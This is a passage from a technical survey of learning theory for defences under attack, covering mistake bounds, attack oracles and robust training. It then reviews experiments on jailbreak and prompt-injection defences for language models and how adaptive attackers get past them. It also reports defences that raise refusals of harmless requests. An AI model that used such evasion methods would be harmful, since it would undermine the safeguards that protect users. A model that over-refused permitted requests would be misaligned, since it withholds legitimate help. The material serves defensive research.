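For the 1,024 thresholds, with labels now free to fit any of them, the learner can trade one kind of error against the other. It can refuse to risk any wrong rejection by accepting every point that some remaining threshold accepts, at the price of up to 1,023 wrong acceptances. It can also allow itself a single wrong rejection, which reduces the wrong acceptances to 44. Halving makes at most ten errors of either kind. The formula gives these bounds on the expected number of errors:

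| Rounds | No wrong rejections | At most one wrong rejection | Halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 107 | 210 |
| 10,000 | 1,023 | 244 | 642 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,023 | 2,044 | 6,335 |

Only the first learner has a bound that holds for an endless run. Every finite class has such a learner, but an infinite class may not, even if its Littlestone dimension is finite. One example is the class of predictors that each accept a single whole number. Suppose a million rounds are split into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 rounds, and each block repeats a new number. A deterministic learner that accepts at least once in every block makes at least 1,000 wrong acceptances if all these numbers are bad. If it never accepts in some block, it makes 1,000 wrong rejections when that block's number is the good one.

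Raman and colleagues show that the effective width W(H) of a class H determines how the best achievable expected number of errors grows with T. To define it, they take Littlestone trees and cut off each path once it contains w positive labels. W(H) is the smallest w for which these trimmed trees have a limited depth. The expected number of errors is bounded if W(H) = 1, of order √T if W(H) is finite but larger, and of order T if W(H) is infinite, which happens exactly when lit(H) is infinite. The class of predictors that accept a single number has effective width 2. Its trimmed trees can have any depth for w = 1, since all the earlier numbers on a path can be bad, but not for w = 2.

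Random checks work only if the attacker can't predict them. An attacker who knows which predictor the learner has drawn can save the good number for rounds in which the learner rejects it. A deterministic learner avoids this problem. In the same example, it can reject each number √T times, then accept it once to find out whether it is good. This causes at most about √T errors of each kind, or 2,000 in total over a million rounds.

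In *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, Chase and Mehalel (2024) extended the idea to every class of finite Littlestone dimension by weighting the predictors according to how often the learner has overruled their acceptances. Their error bound is of order √(lit(H) · T · log T), and for some classes no deterministic learner can improve on it. Randomised learners avoid the √(log T) factor. The gap between deterministic and randomised learners is larger when even the best predictor errs k times. On classes with finite effective width above 1, randomised learners then make on the order of k + √T errors and deterministic ones √(kT), up to logarithmic factors. For k = 1,000 and a million rounds, those expressions come to 2,000 and about 31,600.

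Hidden labels do much less harm if the learner chooses the order of the inputs, as a reviewer with a stored backlog might. For thresholds between 0 and 1, the reviewer can start with the lowest point and accept until the first bad one, then reject everything above it. This makes at most one error, even though the Littlestone dimension is infinite. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) shows that the number of errors can grow at four different rates in this setting. One of these rates, unbounded but at most logarithmic, is new. If the VC dimension is finite, the number of errors grows more slowly than the number of inputs. In the attack protocol, however, the attacker chooses the next input.

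### Labels copied from earlier predictors

A learner that lowers weights instead of discarding predictors can tolerate a few wrong labels, because each counts as one more error by h*. Wrong labels are a bigger problem if they keep coming from the learner's own earlier predictors. In *Learning in an Echo Chamber*, Dmitriev, Franck and colleagues (2025) mention content-moderation systems that treat an older model's decisions as the truth. In each round of their model, the adversary picks an input and returns either its true label or the label that one of the learner's earlier predictors gives it, without telling the learner which. An error counts only if the returned label is the true one.

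Halving fails almost at once. Suppose h_600 is correct. The learner deploys h_512, receives 513 with a positive label, and moves to h_768. The adversary then presents 600 with the negative label that h_512 gives it. The learner discards every threshold from h_600 up, including the correct one.

A learner that trusted reports less would still be vulnerable. It has now deployed one predictor that labels 600 negative and another that labels it positive, and both labels fit what it knows for certain. No later report about 600 can show which label is correct. The adversary can present 600 in every round with the opposite of the learner's prediction, and at the end declare whichever label it used more often to be the true one. The learner is then wrong in at least half of those rounds.

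The learner therefore has to avoid changing its prediction for any point whose label is still uncertain. For thresholds, it can start with h_1, raise the threshold to x only when some x above the current threshold is reported as positive, and ignore all other reports. Such a report must be true, because all the learner's earlier predictors labelled x negative. But if h_1024 is correct, the adversary can present 2, 3, 4 and so on, and cause 1,023 errors. Starting from h_512 and then moving in only one direction reduces the maximum to 512, compared with ten for halving when all labels are true. Dmitriev and colleagues prove that, with N points and T rounds, any learner can be forced to make on the order of min{N, T} errors. If the inputs are drawn at random instead, the number is of order min{N, log T}.

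For a general class, the learner starts from a chosen baseline predictor f and represents each h in H by the set of inputs on which h disagrees with f. It always makes the smallest change to f that accounts for every disagreement proved so far, by changing f only on the intersection of all the sets that contain those disagreements. The number of errors depends on how many times this intersection can grow. The Extended Threshold dimension is the length of the longest sequence of thresholds in the class once all intersections are added, with f chosen to make that length as small as possible. It is 512 in the running example.

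The learner makes at most that many errors. According to the abstract, no algorithm can do better, but the lower bound in Theorem 3 holds only up to a constant factor. The dimension is finite for every finite class, though it can be far larger than the Littlestone dimension. Finding the best f may take exponential time.

The learner may also have to deploy predictors outside H. Suppose H contains all unions of two intervals, and the learner has proof that 100, 500 and 900 are positive. Any member of H that accepts all three must also accept every point between 100 and 500 or every point between 500 and 900. If the learner has previously rejected the points in that gap, it has now given them both labels without proof of either, and the adversary can exploit them in every later round. A learner that accepts only the proven points avoids this and makes at most 1,025 errors on 1,024 points. In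 general, a learner confined to H can keep its errors finite only if, for some baseline f, H contains all the intersections.

None of these bounds limits the total number of successful attacks. Suppose h_1024 is correct and the learner starts with h_512. In round 1 there is no earlier predictor to copy, so the attacker leaves the input 100 unaltered and returns its true label, which h_512 predicts correctly. In every later round the attacker presents 513 and returns the negative label that h_512 gives it. Every attack from round 2 on succeeds, but the learner receives no label that contradicts its prediction, so the error count stays at zero.

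## Can the learning be done before release, against a simulated attacker?

In the attack protocol, the learner improves only when a real attacker succeeds. A developer can avoid some of the harm from these attacks by running the same learner against an attack program before release.

An attack oracle is a program that searches for an alteration to an input that makes a given predictor wrong. A perfect oracle, like the one in the earlier lower-bound proof, finds such an alteration whenever one exists, so a failed search proves that the predictor is robustly correct on that input. A failed search by an imperfect oracle, such as projected gradient descent, doesn't prove this because the oracle may have missed a harmful alteration.

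The predictor stays fixed after release, so the guarantees here limit the error rate rather than the total number of successful attacks. They have the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, attacks succeed on at most a share ε of clean inputs". The examples below use ε = δ = 0.05 and, unless stated otherwise, the 1,024 thresholds, for which lit(H) = 10.

### Stopping when a predictor survives

Montasser and colleagues give a short training method for an imperfect oracle (Algorithm 4). It needs a conservative online learner with mistake bound lit(H).

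1. The oracle attacks the current predictor on the next clean example.
2. If the attack succeeds, the learner receives the altered input with its true label and updates. The count of survived attempts goes back to zero.
3. If the attack fails, the count rises by one.
4. Training stops when a predictor has survived (1/ε) · ln(lit(H)/δ) attempts in a row.

In the example, a predictor has to survive 106 attempts. Theorem 12 sets the method's sample size at (2 lit(H)/ε) · ln(lit(H)/δ), or about 2,120 examples.

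The proof asks how likely a bad predictor is to pass the test. If attacks succeed against a predictor more than 5% of the time, it survives 106 attempts with probability below 0.95^106, or about 0.44%. The learner produces at most eleven predictors, and the eleventh has no errors left to make, so only ten can be bad. The chance that any of them passes is therefore below 4.4%. At worst, each of the ten fails on its 106th attempt and the eleventh then needs 106 more, which makes 1,166 attempts. (The proof counts only 1,060, because it leaves out the eleventh, but the sample is large enough for either figure.)

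Training is often much faster. In the earlier run that ended at h_600, each vulnerable threshold failed on one of the two clean inputs, so finding the failure would take two attempts on average. Six updates would take about 12 attempts, and h_600 would pass the test after about 118 attempts in total.

The method can also release a predictor with a weakness that the same oracle could have found. If attacks succeed on 1% of clean inputs, the predictor has about a 34% chance of surviving 106 attempts. The 1% rate is within the promised 5%, but if nobody updates the predictor, about 10,000 attacks will succeed in a million rounds.

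### Which attacker does this cover?

Theorem 12 covers only the oracle, the simulated attacker used in training. Suppose D produces 100 with a positive label or 900 with a negative one, and the oracle shifts inputs by at most 50 places. The oracle fails in all 106 attempts against the first predictor, h_512, so training ends without an update. After release, an attacker who can change 100 to 600 succeeds whenever the clean input is 100. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the oracle's success rate against h_512 is still zero.

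The attacker's behaviour also has to stay the same. The attacker may use randomness, but its choice may depend only on the current predictor and the clean example, not on earlier attempts. h_512 would also pass the test against an attacker who leaves the first 106 inputs unaltered and then begins to attack. Even the same search program counts as a different attacker if it gets more computing time after release. Montasser and colleagues leave open whether similar guarantees are possible for attackers who adapt, or for a whole family of attack methods.

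The theorem also needs a stronger assumption than the one it states. It requires only that some predictor h* in H has an error rate of zero, or arbitrarily close to zero, when the oracle attacks h* itself. But during training the oracle attacks other predictors, and h* may mislabel the inputs the oracle finds. Suppose the oracle leaves inputs unaltered when it faces h_600 and otherwise always returns 595, whichever clean input it received. Then h_600 has no errors under attack, as the theorem requires. Halving starts with h_512, is told that 595 is positive and later that it is negative, and so has discarded every threshold after two errors. The proof instead assumes that the data is realizable in the usual sense, with a predictor in H that is robustly correct, and it is sound under that assumption.

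### A perfect oracle and CycleRobust

With a perfect oracle, the same survival test gives a much stronger guarantee, which holds against every attacker who stays within U, including those who adapt. A predictor survives an attempt only if no allowed alteration fools it, so the test measures its robust risk. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2020) proved this version first, in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, with the same formula for the number of examples and oracle calls.

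CycleRobust, from the 2021 paper, uses fewer examples but goes through them repeatedly.

1. The online learner supplies its first predictor.
2. The developer goes through the training examples in order and asks the oracle about the current predictor on each one.
3. Whenever the oracle returns an altered input, the learner updates on it and the developer moves on to the next example.
4. After a pass with at least one update, the developer starts another pass. After a pass with none, training ends.

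Training makes at most lit(H) updates, so it always ends, and the final predictor is robustly correct on the whole sample. It also generalises to new inputs, which correctness on the sample alone does not guarantee, because it depends on at most lit(H) of the examples, the ones that caused updates. Removing any of the others would not have changed the predictor, so they act as test examples.

The developer did not choose these test examples in advance, and the proof has to allow for that. Let k = lit(H), and split a sample of m examples into 2k groups. The examples that caused updates lie in at most k of the groups, and the other groups contain about half the sample. There are fewer than 4^k ways to choose k groups. For each choice, a predictor with robust risk above ε passes the remaining tests with probability at most about (1 − ε)^(m/2). Allowing for all the choices gives

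m = 2k + (2/ε)(k ln 4 + ln(1/δ)).

For k = 10 this is about 695 examples, compared with up to 1,166 for the survival test. But it can take up to 7,645 queries, because there can be ten passes with an update and one without. The survival test makes only one query per example. The published count, m · lit(H), omits the final pass. In the run that ends at h_600, all six updates would normally happen early in the first pass, and the second pass would confirm the result, for a total of 1,390 queries.

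This proof also assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same query. Otherwise, removing an example could change the oracle's later answers, and therefore the final predictor.

Both methods work with any conservative online learner that has a finite mistake bound, even if lit(H) is infinite. The perceptron in the earlier example could make at most 121 mistakes. Putting k = 121 into the formula gives about 7,070 examples for CycleRobust, however many features the inputs have.

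A perfect oracle is hard to build because someone has to specify U in it, and the search is generally intractable. A developer who wants protection against several such sets at once can at least build one oracle for each and call them in turn.

### Fewer examples, more queries

CycleRobust needs more examples as lit(H) grows. For a billion thresholds it needs about 1,790 examples, although the VC dimension is still 1. Montasser and colleagues' second method, RLUA (Robust Learner against Unknown Adversaries), removes the dependence on lit(H).

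RLUA first runs CycleRobust on every small subset of the sample to produce a long list of predictors. It then uses the oracle to collect altered inputs that each produce a different pattern of right and wrong answers from the listed predictors. To find each new input, it builds an artificial predictor that is correct only on alterations whose pattern is already in the collection, so the oracle can fool it only with an alteration that has a new pattern. The number of patterns is finite, so eventually the oracle can return nothing new, and the collection contains an example of every pattern the attacker can produce from the sample.

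The last stage is boosting, a standard way of combining moderately accurate predictors. RLUA repeatedly picks a listed predictor that is correct on most of the collected inputs, giving more weight to inputs that earlier picks got wrong. A majority vote of the picks is correct on every allowed alteration of every training example. Finally, RLUA keeps a small random selection of the picks, so that the vote depends on few training examples.

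The size of that selection depends on the dual VC dimension d*, the largest number of predictors in H for which every possible combination of labels occurs on some input. It is 1 for thresholds and equals the VC dimension d for linear classifiers, but in general it can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, which is 2,047 for d = 10. RLUA needs on the order of d · d*²/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors. In the 2021 analysis, the number of oracle queries is lit(H) times a factor exponential in d² · d*².

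So the number of examples no longer depends on lit(H), but the number of queries still does. The threshold construction used earlier to prove the lower bound on successful attacks shows that no method can remove this dependence. When U is arbitrary and unknown, a class is learnable with a perfect oracle and a finite guaranteed number of queries exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite.

An ordinary training method can't simply replace the online learner in these procedures. Suppose the clean input is always 100, with a positive label, and the attacker can turn it into any of the 1,024 points. A developer retrains after every success by choosing the lowest threshold that fits all labels so far. The first predictor is h_100, the oracle returns 101, the next predictor is h_101, the oracle returns 102, and so on. Retraining this way takes 924 updates, while halving takes at most ten.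 The 2020 paper proves more generally that a developer whose only available learner is one that fits the labels it receives may need as many oracle calls as there are allowed alterations, even at VC dimension 1. This result matters in practice because adversarial training, the usual defence, also alternates between searching for harmful alterations and fitting a model to them.

### When the developer knows U

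A developer who knows U exactly does not need the Littlestone dimension to be finite. For thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1, they can compute a robust threshold from U and the clean data, whereas an oracle might only ever return points slightly beyond the current threshold. Partial knowledge of U, such as Ashkezari's list of candidates, lies between knowing U exactly and having only an oracle.

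The developer can use robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM), which chooses a predictor from H that is robustly correct on as many training examples as possible. Researchers treat adversarial training as an approximation of RERM. But *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019) showed that RERM can fail, as can any other method that must release a member of H.

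A simplified example shows why. There are 300 inputs, all positive, and H has one predictor for every choice of 100 weak inputs. For each of its weak inputs, a predictor mislabels one altered version, which every other predictor in H labels correctly. The VC dimension of this class is 1. Suppose D uses only the 200 inputs on which one particular predictor has no weakness. A sample of 100 examples contains at most half of those 200. The developer can choose a predictor with no weakness on the sampled inputs, but its 100 weak inputs must then be among the unseen ones, and D uses at least half of the unseen inputs. On average, the robust risk is at least one quarter. The 2019 proof uses groups of 3m inputs for every m, so no sample size is large enough for all the groups.

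A majority vote of any three predictors in H makes no errors in the example, because no altered input fools more than one of them. The 2019 paper used boosting to find suitable votes for every class of finite VC dimension. Its method uses on the order of d · d*/ε training examples, up to logarithmic factors, and this number can be exponential in d.

### Bagging

*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) replaces boosting with bagging, a much simpler method that trains several predictors on random resamples of the data and combines their predictions by vote. Given n examples, the developer repeats these steps.

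1. Pick a random number t from n/4 to n − 1.
2. Draw t examples, with replacement, from the first t in the sample.
3. Run RERM on them.

The number of repetitions is of order d* + log(1/δ), and the released predictor is the majority vote. If the data is realizable, the predictor's robust risk is of order (d + log(1/δ))/n. The number of examples needed therefore grows only linearly with the VC dimension d and no longer depends on d*.

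To see why voting helps, suppose we fix one alteration of each possible input before drawing any sample. RERM gets every alteration of its training examples right, including the fixed ones, so ordinary learning theory implies that its predictor rarely errs on the fixed alteration of a new input. This holds even if we fix the alteration that fools the largest share of possible RERM predictors, because that choice doesn't depend on any one sample. So for most inputs, no alteration fools half of the voters. A single RERM predictor lacks this protection because the attacker can look for an alteration that fools that predictor.

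There must be enough voters to represent all possible RERM predictors on every input at once, and that number depends on d*. Montasser also proves that it can't be much lower in general. For every d there are classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any learner that makes fewer than d* calls to RERM can fail, however many examples it has. At d = 10 that means 2,047 calls. The earlier method made far more, on the order of n^d, or 10^30 for a thousand examples. The new method's calls can also run in parallel.

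The result also reduces the number of oracle queries RLUA needs. A developer can use a perfect oracle to carry out the RERM step without knowing U, much as CycleRobust does. According to Montasser, combining this with bagging reduces the number of queries from exponential to polynomial in d and d*, multiplied by lit(H). The factor lit(H) cannot be removed, for the reason given above.

Soon afterwards, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently found the same rate with a different form of bagging, which keeps each example with probability one half. They credit Montasser with the slightly earlier result for realizable data. In their proof, they leave out each example in turn and check whether the vote trained on the others withstands every alteration of it. The vote fails for at most 60d examples, whatever the sample size. For thresholds,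 1,200 examples are therefore enough for an average robust risk of at most 5%, even on the interval from 0 to 1. However, the method in its exact form is impractical because it runs RERM on every subset of the sample.

Hanneke and Shaeiri also show that, in the agnostic setting, on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough to come within ε of the lowest robust risk in H. In both the realizable and agnostic settings, ordinary learning without an attacker needs the same order of examples as robust learning. In this worst-case sense, robustness to a known U requires at most a constant factor more data.

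A developer who has only a perfect oracle is worse off in the agnostic setting. Montasser and colleagues' Weighted Majority method guarantees a robust risk of about twice the lowest in H, plus ε. Their other method removes the factor of two, but it searches every subset of the sample (2^1000 subsets for 1,000 examples) for the largest one on which some predictor is robustly correct.

### What each kind of access guarantees after release

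The table assumes realizable data. The first three guarantees hold with probability at least 1 − δ and concern a predictor that nobody updates.

| What the developer has | Condition on H | Guarantee after release |
|---|---|---|
| An imperfect attack oracle | finite Littlestone dimension | The same attacker, with unchanged behaviour, succeeds on at most a share ε of clean inputs |
| A perfect attack oracle | finite Littlestone dimension | Any attacker within U succeeds on at most a share ε |
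| Full knowledge of U | finite VC dimension | Any attacker within U succeeds on at most a share ε |
| No oracle, but the true label after every successful attack | finite Littlestone dimension | Attackers succeed at most lit(H) times in total |

A developer can combine training before release with updates afterwards, because the survival test and CycleRobust both end with an online learner that can keep running. The cap on successful attacks covers all attackers combined, and the oracle counts as one of them if the same h* withstands both the simulated and the real attacks. In that case, each time the oracle fools the learner before release, the cap on real attackers' successes falls by one. This follows from the mistake bound, although it isn't stated in any of these papers.

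How much the simulation helps depends on what the oracle finds. The oracle that shifted inputs by at most 50 places caused no updates, so real attackers could still succeed all ten times. A majority vote from RLUA or bagging can't keep learning after release, because it isn't the current state of an online learner. The developer would have to start a separate online learner, which could use any harmful alterations collected during training as its first examples.

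## What happens when real defences are updated after attacks?

Developers update the defences of language models after attacks by retraining a model or adding written rules, not by using halving or the SOA. No theorem limits how often attackers can succeed against these updated defences. The evidence comes from experiments, most of which replay attacks prepared before the update.

### Why nobody runs the optimal algorithms on large models

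Halving is infeasible for a large neural network, and its cap is too high to be useful. One defence described below is a network with 1.7 billion weights, which its developers train in a 16-bit format, so the cap would be 27.2 billion successful attacks. The network's Littlestone dimension may be much smaller, but nobody has a useful estimate of it at that size.

The SOA has to compute Littlestone dimensions instead. In *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning*, Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2026) point out that this is intractable even for a single round. Approximating the dimension to within a constant factor is already hard when the class and the set of inputs are finite. For some infinite classes of finite Littlestone dimension, no computer program can run the SOA.

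A more practical learner would treat training as a black box, giving labelled examples to an oracle that returns the predictor in H with the fewest errors on them. (This is RERM without the robustness requirement.) But a learner that can access H only through such an oracle can't match the SOA. In the worst case, its mistakes on realizable data grow exponentially with lit(H), so a dimension of 10 can mean on the order of a thousand mistakes instead of ten.

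Earlier methods for the agnostic setting also needed a problematic number of oracle calls. They combined simulated experts, as Montasser and colleagues do for infinite classes, and made T^k calls, where k is itself exponential in lit(H). Most of those experts end up with a sequence of labels that no predictor in H could produce. Attias and colleagues' learner uses a weaker oracle in every round to check whether any predictor in H fits each sequence so far, and drops the sequences that none fits. For a class of VC dimension v, only about t^v sequences can remain after t rounds, so the total number of calls is of order T^(v+1), with the same regret bound. For thresholds, that is about a trillion calls in a million rounds.

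A learner can make fewer calls if it accepts more errors. If it can make only Q calls over T rounds, and Q is much smaller than √T, an adversary can force an expected regret of order T/Q, even on a class of Littlestone dimension 1. With 100 calls in a million rounds, the expected regret is on the order of 10,000 more errors than the best predictor makes.

For a large network, each call would be a training run, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee the fewest possible errors. A network's VC dimension also tends to be at least as large as its number of weights, so the exponent v + 1 would be in the billions.

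### Rules written after a harmful answer

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. In the terms used so far, the plain harmful request is the clean input, and its perturbation set contains all its disguised versions. The attack succeeds if the model gives a harmful answer.

*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) describes a defence that works much like a conservative learner. It updates only when a judge rates an answer 7 or more out of ten for harmfulness. The judge is the same language model with a different prompt. The system then writes a rule about the form of the attack, leaving out its topic, and stores the rule in a text memory. The model's weights never change. When a later prompt seems to have the same form, the system retrieves up to two matching rules and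 decides whether to refuse.

Hu and Hooi tested three models with four published attack methods, using a set of 520 harmful requests. The prompts arrived in a fixed order, and the memory was empty at the start of each method. A separate judge model found that attacks on the undefended models succeeded between 5.1% and 58.0% of the time, depending on the model and the method. With the defence, the range was 0.1% to 3.5%, including the successes that occurred before the system had any rules. The highest of these rates corresponds to about 18 successes in 520 attempts. (The lowest would be half a success, so it can't come from a single pass through the 520 requests.)

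The models' accuracy on general knowledge and mathematics questions stayed within about two points of its original level, but they refused harmless requests more often. On a set of safe prompts that look dangerous, the refusal rate rose from 3.6% with an empty memory to 9.6% with the rules from all four attack methods, although according to the paper's abstract such refusals do not increase as the memory grows. Hu and Hooi attribute the refusals to the step that sorts prompts by form, which misclassifies phrases such as "kill a process" as attacks. But those errors lead to refusals only once there are rules to apply.

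The attacker in this test replays a fixed list of prompts. Hu and Hooi say that the defence also withstands an adaptive attack designed to avoid triggering the rules, but their tables cover only the four fixed methods. An obvious approach for an adaptive attacker would be to look for harmful prompts that the sorting step labels as harmless. The system writes no rule for these, even when the judge finds the answer harmful, so the attacker could use the same prompt again and again.

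### Learning from refusals and from unusual prompts

A defence can also learn from attacks that fail. Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025), in *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, put a small model in front of the language model to rewrite every prompt. If the answer contains one of 208 phrases typical of refusals, the system treats the prompt as harmful and trains the rewriter to make a refusal more likely. A successful attack usually produces no such phrase, so the system does not learn from it. A conservative learner, by contrast, updates after successful attacks but not after failed ones.

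The idea makes sense against automated attacks that revise a rejected prompt a little at a time, because refusing one prompt more firmly may also mean refusing its close variants. But a long series of similar prompts can push the rewriter too far in one direction, so the system weakens any update in the same direction as recent ones. When Kaneko and colleagues removed this feature, the attack success rate on one model rose by 10.9 percentage points.

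They ran five such automated methods against three language models, with about 2,000 harmful prompts mixed with 4,000 harmless ones. Attack success rates were 62% to 99% with no defence, 40% to 62% with a rewriter that never updated, and 23% to 38% with online updates. The updates therefore prevented about 30% to 50% of the attacks that got past the fixed rewriter.

The attacks ran against the defended model and could respond to its answers, so this is a partial test of adaptation. However, all five methods predated the defence, and none was designed to exploit the rewriter or its update rule.

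Kaneko and colleagues measured the effect on harmless requests using perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to a good reference answer. For GPT-4o mini it was 6.8 without a defence, 5.7 with the fixed rewriter and 5.9 with online updates. Perplexity doesn't show how often the model refuses harmless requests, and the update rule could make these refusals more common. If the model wrongly refuses a harmless request, the system treats the refusal as proof that the request was harmful and reinforces the refusal. This resembles the echo chamber that Dmitriev and colleagues studied, where a learner receives its own past predictions as labels.

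*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail, a separate classifier that screens prompts before they reach the language model. The guardrail is built from a small model with 137 million weights. It updates whenever a prompt looks very different from its training data, without checking whether an attack succeeded. The update adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

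Yang and colleagues used ten fixed types of jailbreak. For each type, they updated the guardrail on one prompt at a time and tested it on 50 others. It reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, and the median of those best rates was 100%. On 954 ordinary prompts, some safe and some unsafe, its F1 score stayed at about 85%. (F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a guardrail catches with the share of blocked prompts that really are harmful. A perfect guardrail scores 100%.)

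These results come from favourable conditions. Both the updates and the tests used only jailbreaks that the detector had already flagged as unusual, and no harmless prompt triggered an update. The attacker didn't respond to the new versions.

### Six updates in production

The 1.7-billion-weight network mentioned above is a commercial guardrail from Sangfor Technologies. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company has updated it since April 2026. An update starts when staff confirm a new type of threat and collect at least 30 examples. The threat may be a new way of disguising harmful requests or a harmful topic that the guardrail doesn't cover. Staff learn of some threats from customers and of others from software that looks for clusters of unusual conversations.

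Language models then write about 4,000 new training examples, half of them harmless. The system keeps all the examples that the current guardrail classifies wrongly or with low confidence, along with some of the easier ones. It trains a new guardrail from the original base model on the examples kept from this and all earlier rounds. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, whereas the company's manual process took 40 to 90 hours.

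Ming and colleagues give F1 scores for six updates, which they measured on test sets drawn mainly from customer traffic.

| Threat | Just before its update | Just after | After all six updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
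| Help with gambling | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical notation | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

A higher F1 score doesn't always mean fewer successful attacks. On the role-play test, the original guardrail already caught 97.4% of harmful requests, and the updated one caught 97.7%. The main improvement was in wrongful blocks of harmless requests, which fell from 66.9% to 1.7%. On gambling, the share of harmful requests caught rose from 42.6% to 98.9%, and wrongful blocks fell from 17.8% to 1.5%. After the six updates, scores were slightly higher on five of six public benchmarks and 0.2 points lower on the other.

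In the same experiments, the detector that triggers AdaptiveGuard's updates never fired on the two kinds of misinformation, because they look like ordinary text. AdaptiveGuard therefore never learned to block them, and its F1 score on the territorial claims was 18.8. A cap that allows for missed reports has to use the detection rate of the least visible attack, which was zero here.

Each test set stayed fixed, and nobody attacked the new versions as part of the experiment. But customer traffic continued, and each later update responded to something the previous version had let through. Between April and June the company faced 15 new types of threat. The system dealt with 14, and staff took over the last, an attack in a language with little training data, after two failed attempts. Ming and colleagues don't count individual successes, so nobody can tell from these figures how many attacks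 got through before each update or whether the total was levelling off.

### When the attacker responds to the defence

Fixed tests can make a defence look much stronger than it is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticises the common practice of evaluating new defences with old attack prompts that worked against earlier models. When its researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they fully or substantially broke 12 well-known ones. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites another study in which adaptive attackers got past all eight defences tested. These were meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page.

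Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026), in *AlcaTRAz*, present a defence that uses one learned rule to insert punctuation into prompts. The rule doesn't change after release. Across 33 models, the defence cut the share of attack prompts that got a seriously harmful answer from 49.8% to 26.9%. The researchers tested it only against fixed attacks and don't claim it is robust against anyone who knows the rule.

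*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that learned from the defender's responses over hundreds of rounds. The attacker used more than 20,000 attacks to try to extract secrets from nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that did not fail was a filter in ordinary program code, which checked each answer before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

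Most of these defences stayed the same while the attacker learned, so the results show what can happen to a defence between updates. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) gives this imbalance between attacker and defence as its reason for building a defence that learns too. A few other experiments attack a defence that has already learned from earlier attacks.

*Defense-as-Skill* (2026) tests a guard for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. The researchers optimised the guard, then let the attacker revise its attacks against the final version as many times as against an unguarded agent. The guard lowered the attacks' success rate for all six types of risk, from 43.3% to 8.3% for the type it handled best, but only from 53.3% to 43.3% for the hardest.

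In *CAITLYN* (2026), the attacker could read the rules that the defence had learned, and had up to five attempts to rewrite each of 113 attacks that those rules had blocked. Fifty of these could not succeed, because each needed a particular piece of text that the rules recognised. The attacker got 38 of the other 63 past the defence. The researchers then used these 38 to update the system again, which makes this the closest of the experiments to the attack protocol.

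Those 50 cases also show that realizability is plausible when every version of an attack must contain the same piece of text and harmless inputs never contain it. A rule that looks for that text is then robustly correct, whatever else the attacker changes. The filter that protected the secrets may have held for a similar reason, since it checked the output for something the attacker had to obtain.

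*DARWIN* (2026) goes beyond one update and one response by having an attacker and a guardrail take turns learning from each other. The clearest figures for a long exchange come from software security. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), AI agents attacked and repaired vulnerable programs. The defender changed the code in 117 rounds, and the attacker won 115 of them. In one round, a test confirmed that the repair had stopped the original attack, but the attacker read the repair and found another way in. The rounds came from continuing sessions, so they aren't independent trials, and repairing a program differs from updating a classifier. Still, the attacker had the same advantage as in the theory, where it knows h_t before choosing z_t.

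### Why a lower success rate is not a cap

If an update reduces the success rate on 1,000 test prompts from 50% to 1%, ten prompts still work, and the attacker can look for others that weren't in the test. An experiment to find out whether successes stop would have to let the attacker and the defence keep responding to each other and count every success. None of the tests of updated defences above gives such a total. Hu and Hooi's stream of prompts comes closest, because its success rate includes the attacks the system learned its rules from, but their attacker never changes its method after a refusal.

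An update can also undo an earlier one. If blocking attack A lets attack B through again, and blocking B lets A through again, the attacker can alternate between the two forever. This can't happen with Halving or the SOA, which never mislabel an input again after being corrected on it. The perceptron can mislabel the same input more than once, but the margin still limits its total number of mistakes. Fine-tuning a large network provides neither guarantee.

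Ming and colleagues deal with this by retraining on the examples kept from all earlier rounds. Before each release, a new version must score at least 95 on the new threat and lose at most 5 points on any earlier one. But they compare it only with the version it replaces, so the score on the first threat could fall by up to 25 points over five releases. The actual losses in the table are tiny. On a separate test of requests in classical Chinese, though, the score fell from 97.3 to 93.1 between the third and fifth versions.

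Yang and colleagues also updated a single copy of AdaptiveGuard on all ten attack types in sequence. They tested each type when the guardrail had just learned it, and report no test of the first type after the tenth, so their scores don't show that it still detects the earlier types, as they conclude.

The theory also assumes that the learner finds out the true label, but automated judges often disagree about whether an attack has succeeded. When Hu and Hooi tested one attack on an undefended model, its success rate was 96.0% if they counted every answer without a typical refusal phrase as a success, but 30.4% if they used a model to judge harmfulness. Kaneko and colleagues' defence gets its labels from a similar list of refusal phrases.

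Human raters disagree as well. Reš and colleagues asked five people to score 1,104 answers from 0 to 10. Their agreement was 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The best automated judge differed from their consensus by 1.4 points on average, enough to move a borderline answer across a cut-off such as Hu and Hooi's 7.

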